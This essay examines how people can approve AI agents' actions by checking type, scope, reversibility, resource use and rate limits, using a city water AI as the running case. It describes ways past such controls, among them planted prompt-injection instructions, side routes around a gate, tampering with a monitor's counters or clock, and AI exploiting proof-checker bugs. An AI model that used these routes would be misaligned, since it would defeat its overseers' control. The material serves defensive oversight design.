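# Approving AI actions by what can be checked: reversibility, scope and limits in place of judged merits

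## Approving an action one cannot judge

AI agents are programs built on AI models that take actions as well as answer questions. They can send messages, move money, change software and adjust machinery. Organisations that use them usually require a person or another program to approve some actions first. Approvals that predate AI, such as a bank's second signature or a pharmacist's check of a prescription, have mostly relied on an approver who could tell a good request from a bad one. If an agent is capable enough, its approver may no longer be able to do this. One response is to base approval instead on whether the action is of a permitted type, how much it can affect, whether anyone can undo it, what it uses up and how fast it happens.

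Suppose a city has put an AI in charge of its water supply. One Monday, the AI proposes raising the chlorine dose at one treatment plant from 2.0 to 2.6 milligrams per litre for three weeks. It forecasts that the river will warm and the organic matter in it will change, so that by the weekend the chlorine will run out before the water reaches the far end of the network, where bacteria could then grow. Two engineers must sign off before the pump settings are changed.

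They know the chemistry of each step. More chlorine kills more bacteria, but it also forms more by-products when it meets organic matter, and a change in the water's chemistry can disturb the mineral crust that keeps old pipes from shedding lead. But they cannot weigh these effects against one another for this river in this month. The forecast rests on years of readings from thousands of sensors, and on relations among those readings that nobody at the utility has written down. A laboratory trial with sections of old pipe would take weeks, and by the forecast they have six days. They also have no second city to try the dose on. If they sign and nobody falls ill, they still won't know whether the extra chlorine prevented an outbreak or none was coming.

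Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, separates two reasons an overseer may fail to follow a system's reasoning. Under opacity, the reasoning is hidden, and better tools or fuller disclosure could expose it. Under incomprehensibility, the overseer could see every step and still not follow it. Rost's example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its statistics were simple enough for anyone to understand, but its developer claimed trade secrecy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges go on using the scores, with written warnings about their limits. The engineers may face either condition, and which one it is makes no difference to them on Monday. The distinction matters in the longer run because research on interpreting AI models could remove opacity but might not help with incomprehensibility.

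### What the engineers can check

The *merits* of an action are whether it is wise overall, given its consequences and what people value. The *authorizer* is the person or program that must approve the action before anyone carries it out. A *checkable property* is one that the authorizer can establish without assessing the merits or taking the proposer's word. A *gate* is a mechanism that stands between a proposal and its effect. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of safety controls for AI agents, a gate can allow an action, block it or substitute another before the action irreversibly takes effect. The gate may draw on the proposed action, the record of earlier effects and the scores of *judges*, which are people or models that estimate something no fixed rule can settle and so make errors at some rate. There are formal limits to what any gate can guarantee, but the one at the plant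 simply keeps the pumps as they are until two people have signed.

The engineers can establish a good deal without following the forecast. They can check whether the plant's *whitelist*, its list of permitted chemicals, pumps and doses, includes chlorine at 2.6 milligrams per litre. They can read the access settings to learn the AI's *scope*, meaning everything it has the power to affect, and use the network map to see which districts drink from this plant. The map gives a first estimate of the *blast radius*, which is how much damage this one action could do if it went wrong, though knock-on effects may travel by routes that no map shows. They can ask whether the change is *reversible*, meaning that someone with the authority to do so could fully restore the prior state before others have acted on the change. The pump setting is easy to restore, but nobody can take back water that people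 have already drunk. The engineers can also calculate resource use, which at a plant treating 100 million litres a day comes to an extra 60 kilograms of chlorine daily. Finally, they can use the control log to count how often the AI has changed the dose this week, and by how much, and compare the total with a *rate limit*, a cap on the number of actions or the amount of change in a given time.

A wrong dose could pass all of these checks. Their appeal is that they require little of the person checking. Rost argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern are roughly equal in intellect, and that several familiar safeguards tacitly depend on this. A central bank may explain itself badly, but a legislature can still see whether inflation is on target and change the bank's leadership, so one safeguard makes up for the weakness of another. Rost argues that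 once overseers cannot evaluate performance, the safeguards weaken together, because they all depend on the ability to do so. Reading a list of permitted doses requires little or none of that ability.

Rost's main case is a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate, which is very different from a dosing program, but the paper extends the pattern to any system too capable for its overseers' tools. Four of the six requirements Rost tests fail for structural reasons. Rost thinks better institutional design could repair some failures, including that of scope limits, whose boundaries an independent body would enforce. Scope limits also erode, because people give more tasks to a system that does well, a crisis is used to excuse an overstep, and few domains have clear boundaries. The city, for example, could widen the AI's remit plant by plant, with a proper vote each time.

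The engineers might trust the AI because its last hundred dose changes went well, much as a patient trusts a surgeon. Rost allows that this can work while the gap in ability is moderate. But as the gap widens, the system's own interventions make it harder to tell what would have happened without them, and the system may come to influence the measures others use to rate it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also points out that an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A hundred routine adjustments are decent evidence about the next one, but rather poor evidence about a three-week departure from normal practice.

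### Proposals that sort actions by type

Tomašev and two colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a design, not yet tested by experiment, for handing tasks to AI agents. Of the eleven task characteristics they list, two matter most here. Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to validate the outcome, and reversibility is how far the effects can be undone. An untrusted agent may take a task whose result a program can test, but a task whose result is hard to test needs a trusted agent or expensive supervision. Reversibility then determines what happens after a failure. The system may reassign a failed step if it is reversible, but must stop or call a person if it is irreversible and important. For critical infrastructure, including the city's water, Tomašev and colleagues would grant no standing permissions. The agent would receive access only when it needed it, for that task only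 and for its duration, with human approval where appropriate.

They also have a rule that tasks which are hard to test should be split until each part has an outcome someone can verify. This partly works at the plant. Someone can verify that the pump delivers 2.6 milligrams, and can check the chlorine level at the farthest tap on Saturday. But whether this dose is better than the alternatives, with by-products and lead counted in, depends on how the parts trade off, and nobody can verify that even after the task is split.

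*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which concerns software security, is more prescriptive. It limits how far an action may be automated according to five properties: the harm if the action is wrong, how quickly someone can undo it, whether the decision window is shorter than a competent review, whether a check independent of the acting model exists, and whether an adversary could shape the inputs. Ghanem ranks reversibility first because undoing an error limits its harm. The limits range from manual work, through advice, approval of each action and "bounded autonomy", to full autonomy. Under bounded autonomy, an accountable person defines in advance a set of reversible actions with limited consequences. The machine can take these actions without approval, while people keep a veto and audit a sample afterwards.

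Under the scheme, the machine could only advise on the chlorine proposal and a person would decide, because the possible harm is high and no independent check of the forecast exists. Ghanem calls it theatre to make people approve what they cannot competently evaluate. But handing the decision back to the engineers does not improve their knowledge of the river. They would have to choose a dose themselves, with a forecast they can neither confirm nor dismiss. A smaller change of 0.1 milligrams for one day might fit inside an envelope if the utility showed that it had limited consequences and was quick to undo, and if the decision could not wait for a review.

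To show that an action has limited consequences, somebody has to define "limited consequences", and the proposals rely on judgement for this more than is apparent from their tables. The kilograms of chlorine are recorded, but somebody has to use judgement to estimate how severe the harm would be if the dose were wrong. Ghanem leaves the thresholds to the accountable owner, who can at least set them in advance for a whole class of actions, which is easier than judging one proposal against a deadline.

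Governments have started to ask for similar sorting. Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, calls on organisations to require human approval at defined checkpoints, such as those triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. These triggers determine when a person must review an action, but not what the person can learn from reviewing it. People who work on reversibility do not present it as a sufficient test. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into five recovery classes, also keeps severity, authorization and domain-specific limits as considerations.

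### Better judgement, or no delegation

Some researchers would rather improve the authorizer's judgement than work around it. Their field is called scalable oversight, and its best-known method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. The theory is that each debater will expose the other's errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people who were not experts in the subject. Across five experiments, 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. The team arranged for about half of them to start from a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI expert argued for one answer and took questions,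 going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

The engineers are in the second situation, with one system arguing for its own proposal. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had the lone expert defend each answer in turn, true or false. A real water system presumably tries to be right more often than that. However, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews several earlier experiments that point the same way. When the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges did worse with a lone adviser than with a debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

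The utility should probably commission an opponent for its AI, but it should not expect too much from one. The 57.6% score on those questions beats the 50% expected from a coin toss but is too low to rely on when dosing a city's water. Pooling several judges by weighted vote did better, at 65.3%, but those questions had known answers, which the chlorine question lacks. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debate can end in the correct verdict and still leave the judge with a slanted picture, because the rules need not control which further facts the debaters bring up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews tests on four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method's rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank debate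 against its alternatives for agents in real use. If the opponent comes from the same family of models as the water AI, the two will also tend to miss the same errors, as Ghanem warns.

The other answer is to keep such decisions away from the AI. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, including agencies of six other countries, advise the operators of physical infrastructure. They treat systems that deliver chemical agents as a safety matter, which covers the chlorine pumps. The trade publication CyberScoop quotes them as saying that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most current agents, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They accept AI that makes recommendations to support operators'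 decisions.

There are good reasons for this position. The plant ran before it had the AI, its staff understand the ordinary dose, and 2.0 milligrams is a long-standing default. Refusing a proposal nobody understands does little harm when there is a tolerable default. Refusal is riskier when the default itself may be dangerous, as it is here if the forecast is right, and the engineers cannot tell whether it is.

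The distinction between advising and deciding also depends on whether a person can judge the advice. Wisconsin's judges could treat a COMPAS score as advice because they could form their own view. Rost doubts that the distinction lasts once that ability is gone, and an engineer who signs a recommendation without being able to evaluate it has in effect left the decision to the AI. Keeping decisions with humans therefore requires people who are able to make them, and relying on AI tends to erode that ability. CISA and its partners list the loss of manual operating skills among the risks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI would do more efficiently, so that they can still judge the outcome of what they delegate.

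Property checks remain useful under either answer. An authorizer who reads a good debate will still sometimes be wrong, and a city that forbids AI decisions may still approve AI advice with little scrutiny. In both cases, it matters what a wrongly approved action can do.

### The question in exact form

Suppose the worst about the engineers' judgement. Among proposals that pass every check, they are exactly as likely to sign a harmful one as a harmless one. Their approval then carries no information about merits, and by Bayes' rule

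$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{passed and signed}) = P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{passed}).$$

If engineers cannot judge the merits of proposals, and one in twenty of those that pass the checks is harmful, then on average one in twenty of those they sign is harmful too. A second signature from someone equally unable to judge does not change that fraction. Real engineers will usually do somewhat better, since they would notice a dose of 26 milligrams even without a whitelist. The assumption is still useful because it separates the protection the checks provide from the good sense of the people applying them. We can then ask which harms the checks exclude on their own, by stopping some actions and limiting the rest.

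## Which properties a gate can check

Some of the engineers' checks are easier to automate than others. A program can refuse a dose of 2.6 milligrams by comparing it with the highest dose on a list, but no such comparison can establish that somebody will turn the pump back down before anyone drinks the water. Computer scientists worked out much of this difference before AI agents existed, while studying firewalls, access controls and other mechanisms that monitor a running program and stop it before it breaks a rule.

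### Violations that show at a definite moment

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. The monitor has a record of the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take, but no information about later steps or what the program might have done instead. It can therefore enforce a rule only if each run of the program passes or fails on its own. Later steps must also be unable to repair a breach, because the program might stop before taking them. And every breach must occur after a finite number of steps, since the monitor has to intervene at a particular step.

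Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a *safety property*. It is a technical term, and many safety properties have nothing to do with anyone's safety. Let $P$ be the set of permitted runs, $x$ a run, and $x_{\le n}$ its first $n$ steps. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\ \forall y:\ x_{\le n}\,y \notin P.$$

In words, every forbidden run has a beginning that already condemns it, whatever continuation $y$ comes afterwards.

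One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages once it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and then blocks any attempt to send. A monitor can also enforce access control, because the violation is complete as soon as someone attempts an operation without the right to perform it.

A gate cannot check some familiar security properties. For example, whether a program leaks a secret by printing the number 7 depends on whether it would still have printed 7 if the secret had been different, and a record of one run contains no evidence about that. A gate also cannot check that nobody waits forever for a resource, because any wait, however long, might still end. Similarly, a gate can prevent a seller from doing anything except serve a customer who has paid, but it cannot make the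 seller serve, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

There are also safety properties that a gate cannot enforce. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds is breached at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent the breach by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Schneider notes that the rule becomes enforceable if the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds a more general theory on this point, separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

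At the water plant, the gate can block a pump command, but it can only observe the river getting warmer. It can guarantee that the AI never sets the dose above 3 milligrams. A sensor would show the exact minute chlorine at the farthest tap fell below some minimum, but the gate cannot guarantee that this never happens, because refusing commands does not keep chlorine in the pipes. If the AI's forecast is right, refusing this command would cause the level to fall.

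### Guarantees before an irreversible step

Shawn Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* presents a theory of which properties a gate can check when an AI agent's actions can't be undone. Ray's running example is an assistant that handles a person's email and payments under three policies. The privacy rule forbids it to email personal information to anyone not on an approved list. The payment cap limits how much it may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The revocation rule forbids it to send anything once the user has withdrawn access. The cap and the revocation rule depend on recorded facts, such as amounts, recipients and dates. The privacy rule depends on whether a text contains personal information, and Ray assumes a fallible judge decides that.

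Ray first treats the easier case, in which every fact a policy depends on is available and correct. A good gate then has two properties. It is *sound* if no series of proposals can get a violation past it, and *transparent* if it never blocks or alters anything in a series of proposals that complies. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that blocks everything is sound. Ray proves that a gate can have both properties exactly when the policy is a safety property and a program can work out, from the record so far and the new proposal, whether allowing the proposal would violate the policy. The main version of the theorem covers gates whose memory is limited to a few storage slots and some counters, which is roughly what caps and quotas need in practice.

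For one direction of the proof, a gate can enforce a safety property by keeping a record of past actions and blocking any proposal that would complete a violation. For the converse, if the policy is not a safety property, there is a forbidden run whose every beginning could still lead to a compliant run. If the steps of this forbidden run are proposed one at a time, a transparent gate must approve each one, because the run may still comply and a transparent gate does not interfere with compliant runs. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden run. This remains true even if the gate can randomize its decisions or substitute one action for another.

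Earlier theorists had described a stronger monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can hold actions back and release them later. It can enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because it can queue each payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray's gate can't do this, because it has to decide on the payment when the agent proposes it. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money is already gone. If it blocks the payment, the customer may have been about to confirm. The edit automaton's extra power depends on actions being able to wait. Many can, such as the large transfers that a bank holds overnight, but the chlorine proposal can wait a few days at most before the forecast shortage arrives.

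The theorem also depends on how Ray treats inaction. Ray counts only the effects of the agent's actions, so a blocked proposal adds nothing to the record and refusal always counts as safe. This is reasonable for an assistant, because an unsent email cannot leak anything. It suits the plant less well, because the default dose may itself be dangerous.

### Rules that can be analysed in advance

A rule can be useless even if the gate applies it faithfully. For instance, its conditions might contradict one another, so that it never blocks anything. Before relying on a rule, the utility would want to know that at least one sequence of actions would trigger it. Ray shows that what the rule's language allows determines whether there is a general way to check this.

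Caps are easy to analyse because their counters only go up. Once a total has passed the cap, the size of the excess doesn't matter, so a counter with a cap of 100 needs only 102 values: 0 to 100, and "over". The number of recipients doesn't matter because each has a separate total, so if any sequence of payments can break the rule, a sequence to a single recipient can too. Revocation needs only one on/off flag. A program can search all the combinations, using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the rules. Daily caps can be checked the same way if each day gets its own counter and the date comes from a clock the agent cannot set. Otherwise, the agent could change the date to start a new allowance at any time.

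If the language also has two counters that can go down as well as up, and conditions that test whether either is zero, its rules can express any computer program. Someone could then write a rule that blocks an action only if a certain program eventually finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether programs finish, so no tool can determine, for every rule in such a language, whether it will ever block anything. The same limit can apply when counters only go up, if rules may compare them with one another.

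The gate could still apply such a rule one step at a time, and many individual rules in a rich language are clear. But the utility would lose the assurance that software can check any rule its staff write. A manager might like the AI to regain part of its allowance after a quiet week, and a few features of that kind, freely combined, could produce a rule book that software can't analyse. A plain daily limit is cruder, but software can still analyse it.

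### The five properties under this test

A gate can easily enforce three of the engineers' checks: whether the action is of a permitted type, how much chlorine it uses and how often the AI has changed the dose. These facts are all recorded. Any breach happens at a particular command, so blocking that command prevents it. The utility can also enforce each rule with a separate monitor, since monitors that run side by side enforce all of their rules together.

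Schneider adds two practical warnings. The monitored program must not be able to alter the monitor's records, or it could reset the monitor's counters. The rule's terms must also cover everything they are meant to. A ban on sending messages, for example, works only if the monitor detects every way of sending one, including those deep in the system. At the plant, a rule about the chlorine pump's settings would have a similar gap. The dose is the amount of chlorine per litre, so the AI could raise it without touching that pump, by sending less water past it.

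A gate can determine only part of an action's possible effect from records. It can check scope, because scope is access control, and refuse any command outside it. It can't check blast radius this way, because estimating knock-on effects takes a model of how the water system and the people who depend on it behave. The network map is a simple model of that kind.

Reversibility looks like a fact about the action, but it is a claim about possible futures. Let $T(s,a)$ be the state that results when someone takes action $a$ in state $s$. At a minimum, undoing $a$ requires some series of later steps $b_1,\dots,b_k$ that leads back:

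$$\exists\, b_1,\dots,b_k:\quad T(\cdots T(T(s,a),b_1)\cdots,b_k)=s.$$

The full definition also requires that someone with the authority can take those steps in time. The control log contains $s$ and $a$ but not $T$, which is a model of the world. If the engineers once reversed a similar change, the log shows that it was possible then. If nobody ever tried, the log is no evidence either way. A rule that somebody must eventually undo every change would fail in the same way as the rule about payments and confirmations.

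Ray's theory does leave room for a rule against irreversible actions. A gate can enforce it if a trusted source supplies the correct answer to whether each proposed action is reversible. The gate then only has to look up the answer, and all the difficulty lies in producing it. For a text file with a complete version history, software can produce the answer, because engineers know exactly how the software stores and restores files. For the pump setting, the manufacturer's manual and a test are enough. For the water, the answer depends on how fast the water travels through the pipes and when people turn on their taps. How far an action counts as reversible in cases like these needs a more careful definition, but in every case someone has to supply a $T$ and vouch for it.

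A gate is even less able to check an action's merits. Whether 2.6 milligrams of chlorine is wise depends on what would have happened at 2.0, so, as with the leaked secret, one run can't be judged without considering others. There may also be no moment at which the choice definitively turns out wrong, because the extra chlorine can be expensive and unpopular in the first week and stop an outbreak in the third.

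Even with a perfect $T$ that gave the results of every dose, the engineers would still have to decide how much exposure to by-products is acceptable in return for a lower risk of infection. Residents may disagree about that, and no measurement will settle it. The city can settle part of it beforehand by adopting a maximum dose, which a gate can enforce exactly. But the gate checks only that the dose is within the maximum, and can't check whether the people who set the maximum chose well.

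### When a rule needs a judge

No exact test can check every part of Ray's privacy rule, so a judge, in this case an AI model, gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. The judge can miss a violation or cause the gate to block something harmless. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks, and for any given scores there is a best possible trade-off between the two errors. If the scores carry no information, like the signatures of engineers who cannot judge merits, the gate has to block 95% of all actions to stop 95% of the harmful ones.

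Errors also build up over a long task. If a judge misses 5% of violations and an agent makes 20 independent attempts at a violation, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

Ray uses a method called conformal calibration to set a threshold with some assurance. The judge scores $n$ known violations, and the method ranks the scores from lowest to highest. For a target of missing at most 5% of violations, the threshold is the score at rank $0.05\,(n+1)$, rounded down. The assurance holds on average, and only if future violations resemble the collected ones. With fewer than 19 examples, the rank rounds down to zero, so no threshold meets the target with any assurance and the procedure blocks everything.

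Ray tried this with 23 judges, including small open models, commercial models and dedicated safety filters. They scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents obey hostile instructions planted in the material they read. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Given one of each, the judges scored the attacker's goal higher between 66% and 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and bigger models were not reliably better. Ray repeatedly split the examples in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The half used to set the threshold contained 17 or 18 attackers' goals, and at the 5% target every judge's threshold blocked everything.

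The shortage of examples caused this result, and better judges would not have changed it. The shortage also occurs outside the experiment. A water utility, for example, does not have 19 known disastrous dose changes at its plant to calibrate a judge with. At a looser target of 10%, one of the judges, Google's Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. At 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the statistical uncertainty extended to 26.4%, so Ray does not count the target as met.

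Ray then put gates in front of a working agent, built on a small model with 7 billion parameters, and ran it 949 times under each condition. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. With a gate whose judge had 3 billion parameters, 4 did, but the gate blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a set of office tasks where no attack had succeeded even without a gate, the same gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. A gate with a larger judge and a higher threshold blocked only 12% of calls but let 30 attacks through, a reduction that could have been due to chance.

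In a separate test, Ray gave judges pairs of identical actions, one prompted by the user and the other by untrusted text. The 7-billion-parameter judge rated the unauthorised version as riskier in nearly every pair, but the 3-billion-parameter judge gave both versions the same score in 108 of 123 pairs. The stricter gate, which stopped almost every attack, relied on the smaller judge. Since that judge could seldom tell an authorised request from a planted one, much of the gate's protection probably came from blocking most of what the agent tried to do. Both judges are small models by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might offer a much better trade-off between stopping attacks and allowing legitimate actions.

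Blocking also changes what an agent does next. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without the 3-billion-parameter gate. In 34 tasks, an attack succeeded only without the gate. In 5 others, it succeeded only with the gate, because the blocked agent went on to do something else. Ray proves that tests on fixed examples and records of agents running without a gate, even together, are not enough in general to predict how well a gate will work once agents react to it. A utility would have to test the gate and the agent together to find out. Text written to mislead a judge can also make it miss far more violations, but it doesn't affect a payment cap, which doesn't depend on the judge.

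Ray advises turning whatever one can into exact rules and leaving only the rest to judges. For the chlorine proposal, judges would still have to decide the question the engineers most want answered.

### Checking what nobody understands

A proposal can be checkable even when it is beyond understanding, as an example from mathematics shows. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which people write proofs so that a computer can test every step.

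Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Alpöge thinks the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be far too long in print for any human to check. Alpöge also admitted presenting "a complete argument before having mastered" the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, said that the proof is extremely likely to be correct and that no human understands it yet.

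Even so, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that experts had vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis and that the 17 million lines compiled without errors on dozens of people's machines. It also reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the library's statement, and that several separately written proof checkers accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems rested on only three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers finished the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

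Schneider's warning about protecting the monitor also applies to proof checkers, which are small compared with what they check but can still have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding these bugs during 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen an AI try this without being told to. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness, and this checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's work. The communities also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so that no code in the original files could interfere.

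Rost's distinction between hidden reasoning and reasoning that people cannot follow therefore needs a further one, between reasoning that can be checked and reasoning that cannot. Reasoning that nobody can follow may still be checkable if there are fixed rules for what counts as a valid step and a short statement of what the steps should prove. Human judgement was still necessary, but only for the statement. If the library's definition had been wrong, 17 million valid lines would have proved something other than the Riemann hypothesis. The definition is short enough for experts to read, and they had read it.

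The chlorine proposal has no equivalent. Nobody has written a short statement of what makes a dose right, and residents could reasonably reject one if somebody did. There are also no fixed rules for predicting next Saturday's bacteria from sensor readings. Even if an AI printed out its whole calculation and a computer confirmed the arithmetic, nobody would be surer what will happen in the river.

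### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want the same kind of checker for practical decisions. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed that machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers should be built not to operate without a proof that their next action is safe. David Dalrymple and colleagues have described the parts such a system would need. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

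The case for proof is strongest where someone is trying to defeat the safeguards. Testing covers only the situations the testers thought of, so an adversary can look for one they missed. An AI might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. A proof covers every situation the model includes, and no system can do what is truly impossible, however intelligent it is.

Sceptics reply that a proof is about symbols, and its conclusions apply to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods on a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could show that the computer's design was free of errors for every permitted input, but not that the rover would land, because that also depended on the Martian atmosphere, the parachute and every circuit working on the day. Similarly, designers of self-driving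 cars can prove things about how a car's software plans its route, but the plan is based on information about the street from sensors and learned perception systems, which is incomplete and sometimes wrong.

Biology is harder still, because proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it might do in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium that scientists had reduced to little more than its essential genes.

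Supporters of the approach can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. A proof can then set an upper limit on the risk instead of ruling out any failure. For the plant, it might show that if the river stays within a stated temperature range and chlorine decays no faster than a stated rate, its level at the farthest tap stays above the minimum. This would be useful because the engineers could examine the assumptions one by one before any emergency. But they would still need to know whether the assumptions are true, and how likely the river is to leave the stated range.

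Progress in automated proof does not close that gap. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks for a problem that had been open since 1859, so proving things is evidently getting easier fast. But a proof about the river is still only as good as the model of the river. AI may improve the models as well, and the water AI's forecast is presumably an example, but engineers still have to compare a model's predictions with what happens to find out whether it is right. They can do this every day for chlorine levels at the taps. For outbreaks, which the city hopes to see once in a generation or never, they would have too little data to settle the question.

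Proof is more useful at the plant when applied to the gate. The gate's software is small, and its specification is exact. It must never pass on a command to set the dose above 3 milligrams, whatever the AI sends. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The city could require such a proof from the gate's supplier. The proof would cover only the command that reaches the pump, so the utility would still need a meter downstream to measure how much chlorine enters the water.

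## Whitelists and limits on access

A gate can enforce a whitelist exactly, but how much that protects the city depends on what the utility puts on the list and whether the AI can act without going through the gate.

### Refusal by default

Security engineers worked out the main principles long before AI agents existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight of them for computers that several people share. One is refusal by default, under which nobody has access to anything unless a rule grants it. If someone forgets to put a necessary permission on a whitelist, people soon notice because work stops, whereas a dangerous item missing from a list of forbidden ones may go unnoticed until somebody exploits the gap.

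In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had an AI model turn written policies into rules for agents' *tool calls*, the structured commands through which an agent acts. Some of the rules blocked too much, and others had no effect. One draft rule blocked every tool until the agent had verified the customer's identity, including the two tools that verify identity. Anyone trying out the rule would have noticed this almost at once. Other rules forbade sending anything to an unknown recipient, but the model had attached them to tools with no "recipient" field, so they never blocked anything. In tests on a simulated workplace chat, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded under those rules, and all 15 got past a rule with this fault.

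The principle of *least privilege* is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate if somebody misuses a privilege. An AI that sets the chlorine dose at one plant needs to read the sensors and control one pump. It doesn't need the billing records, the valves at other plants or the accounts that control everyone's access. The engineers can work out which privileges it needs from a description of the job, without following the forecast.

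Saltzer and Schroeder also call for complete mediation, meaning a check on every access to every object, even during start-up and maintenance. If the chlorine pump takes commands from a maintenance laptop as well as from the gate, an AI that can reach the laptop can bypass the whitelist. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a design that closes such side routes by having tools accept only commands that carry the gate's signed approval. None of the 10,000 direct calls in Fatmi's own test got through. The gate also refuses or postpones an action when the rules are missing or the check breaks down. Fatmi deliberately does not have the gate judge whether an action is a good idea, because that would make its decisions unpredictable.

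### Types, targets and values

A whitelist can specify which types of action an AI may take, which targets it may act on, and which values it may use. Suppose the plant's whitelist has a single entry, "set a chlorine dose". The AI cannot change the fluoride, open a valve or email residents, but it could still set a dose of 26 milligrams per litre at every plant in the city. If the entry also names the pump at this plant as the target, the AI cannot change the dose at other plants. Adding a range of 1.5 to 3.0 milligrams per litre rules out doses of 26 and zero. The whitelist still allows the proposed dose of 2.6, and any other dose in the range, regardless of conditions in the river.

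Whitelisting types of action can prevent many attacks, even without other limits. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) includes results for a simple filter on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Ray used to test judges. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and picks the tools the task needs, and the agent gets only those. Attacks succeeded in 6.5% of runs, compared with 40.2% when the only protection was to mark untrusted text as untrusted. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did with no protection.

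But an agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment tool, and without a rule about targets it can pay anyone. When Yu and colleagues tried the same kind of filter on banking tasks with a smaller model, 11.8% of attacks still succeeded. The filter also removed tools that tasks needed, and the share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 58.3%. A rule on targets and values can be stricter and less disruptive, for example by letting an agent send chat messages only to its own user.

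### Limits the agent cannot ignore

The city could write "never exceed 3 milligrams" in the AI's instructions, or it could install a pump controller that rejects anything higher. The instruction works only if the AI reads it correctly, remembers it and follows it, while the controller works even if the AI does none of these. A password that opens only one plant's controls, or a network with no connection to the billing system, also limits the AI without depending on it to follow an instruction.

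Yu and colleagues compared telling a model the rules with enforcing them at a simulated airline service desk. When they showed a fairly small open model the airline's policy, 66.3% of its booking changes broke at least one of the clauses they tracked. With a gate enforcing rules drawn from the same policy, 2.6% did. The first figure is high partly because of a strict reading of one clause, which requires a fresh "yes" from the customer for each change. On a looser reading it is 36.8%, still far too high for anyone relying on the instruction. The agent completed no fewer tasks with the gate, since it could look for another way after a refusal.

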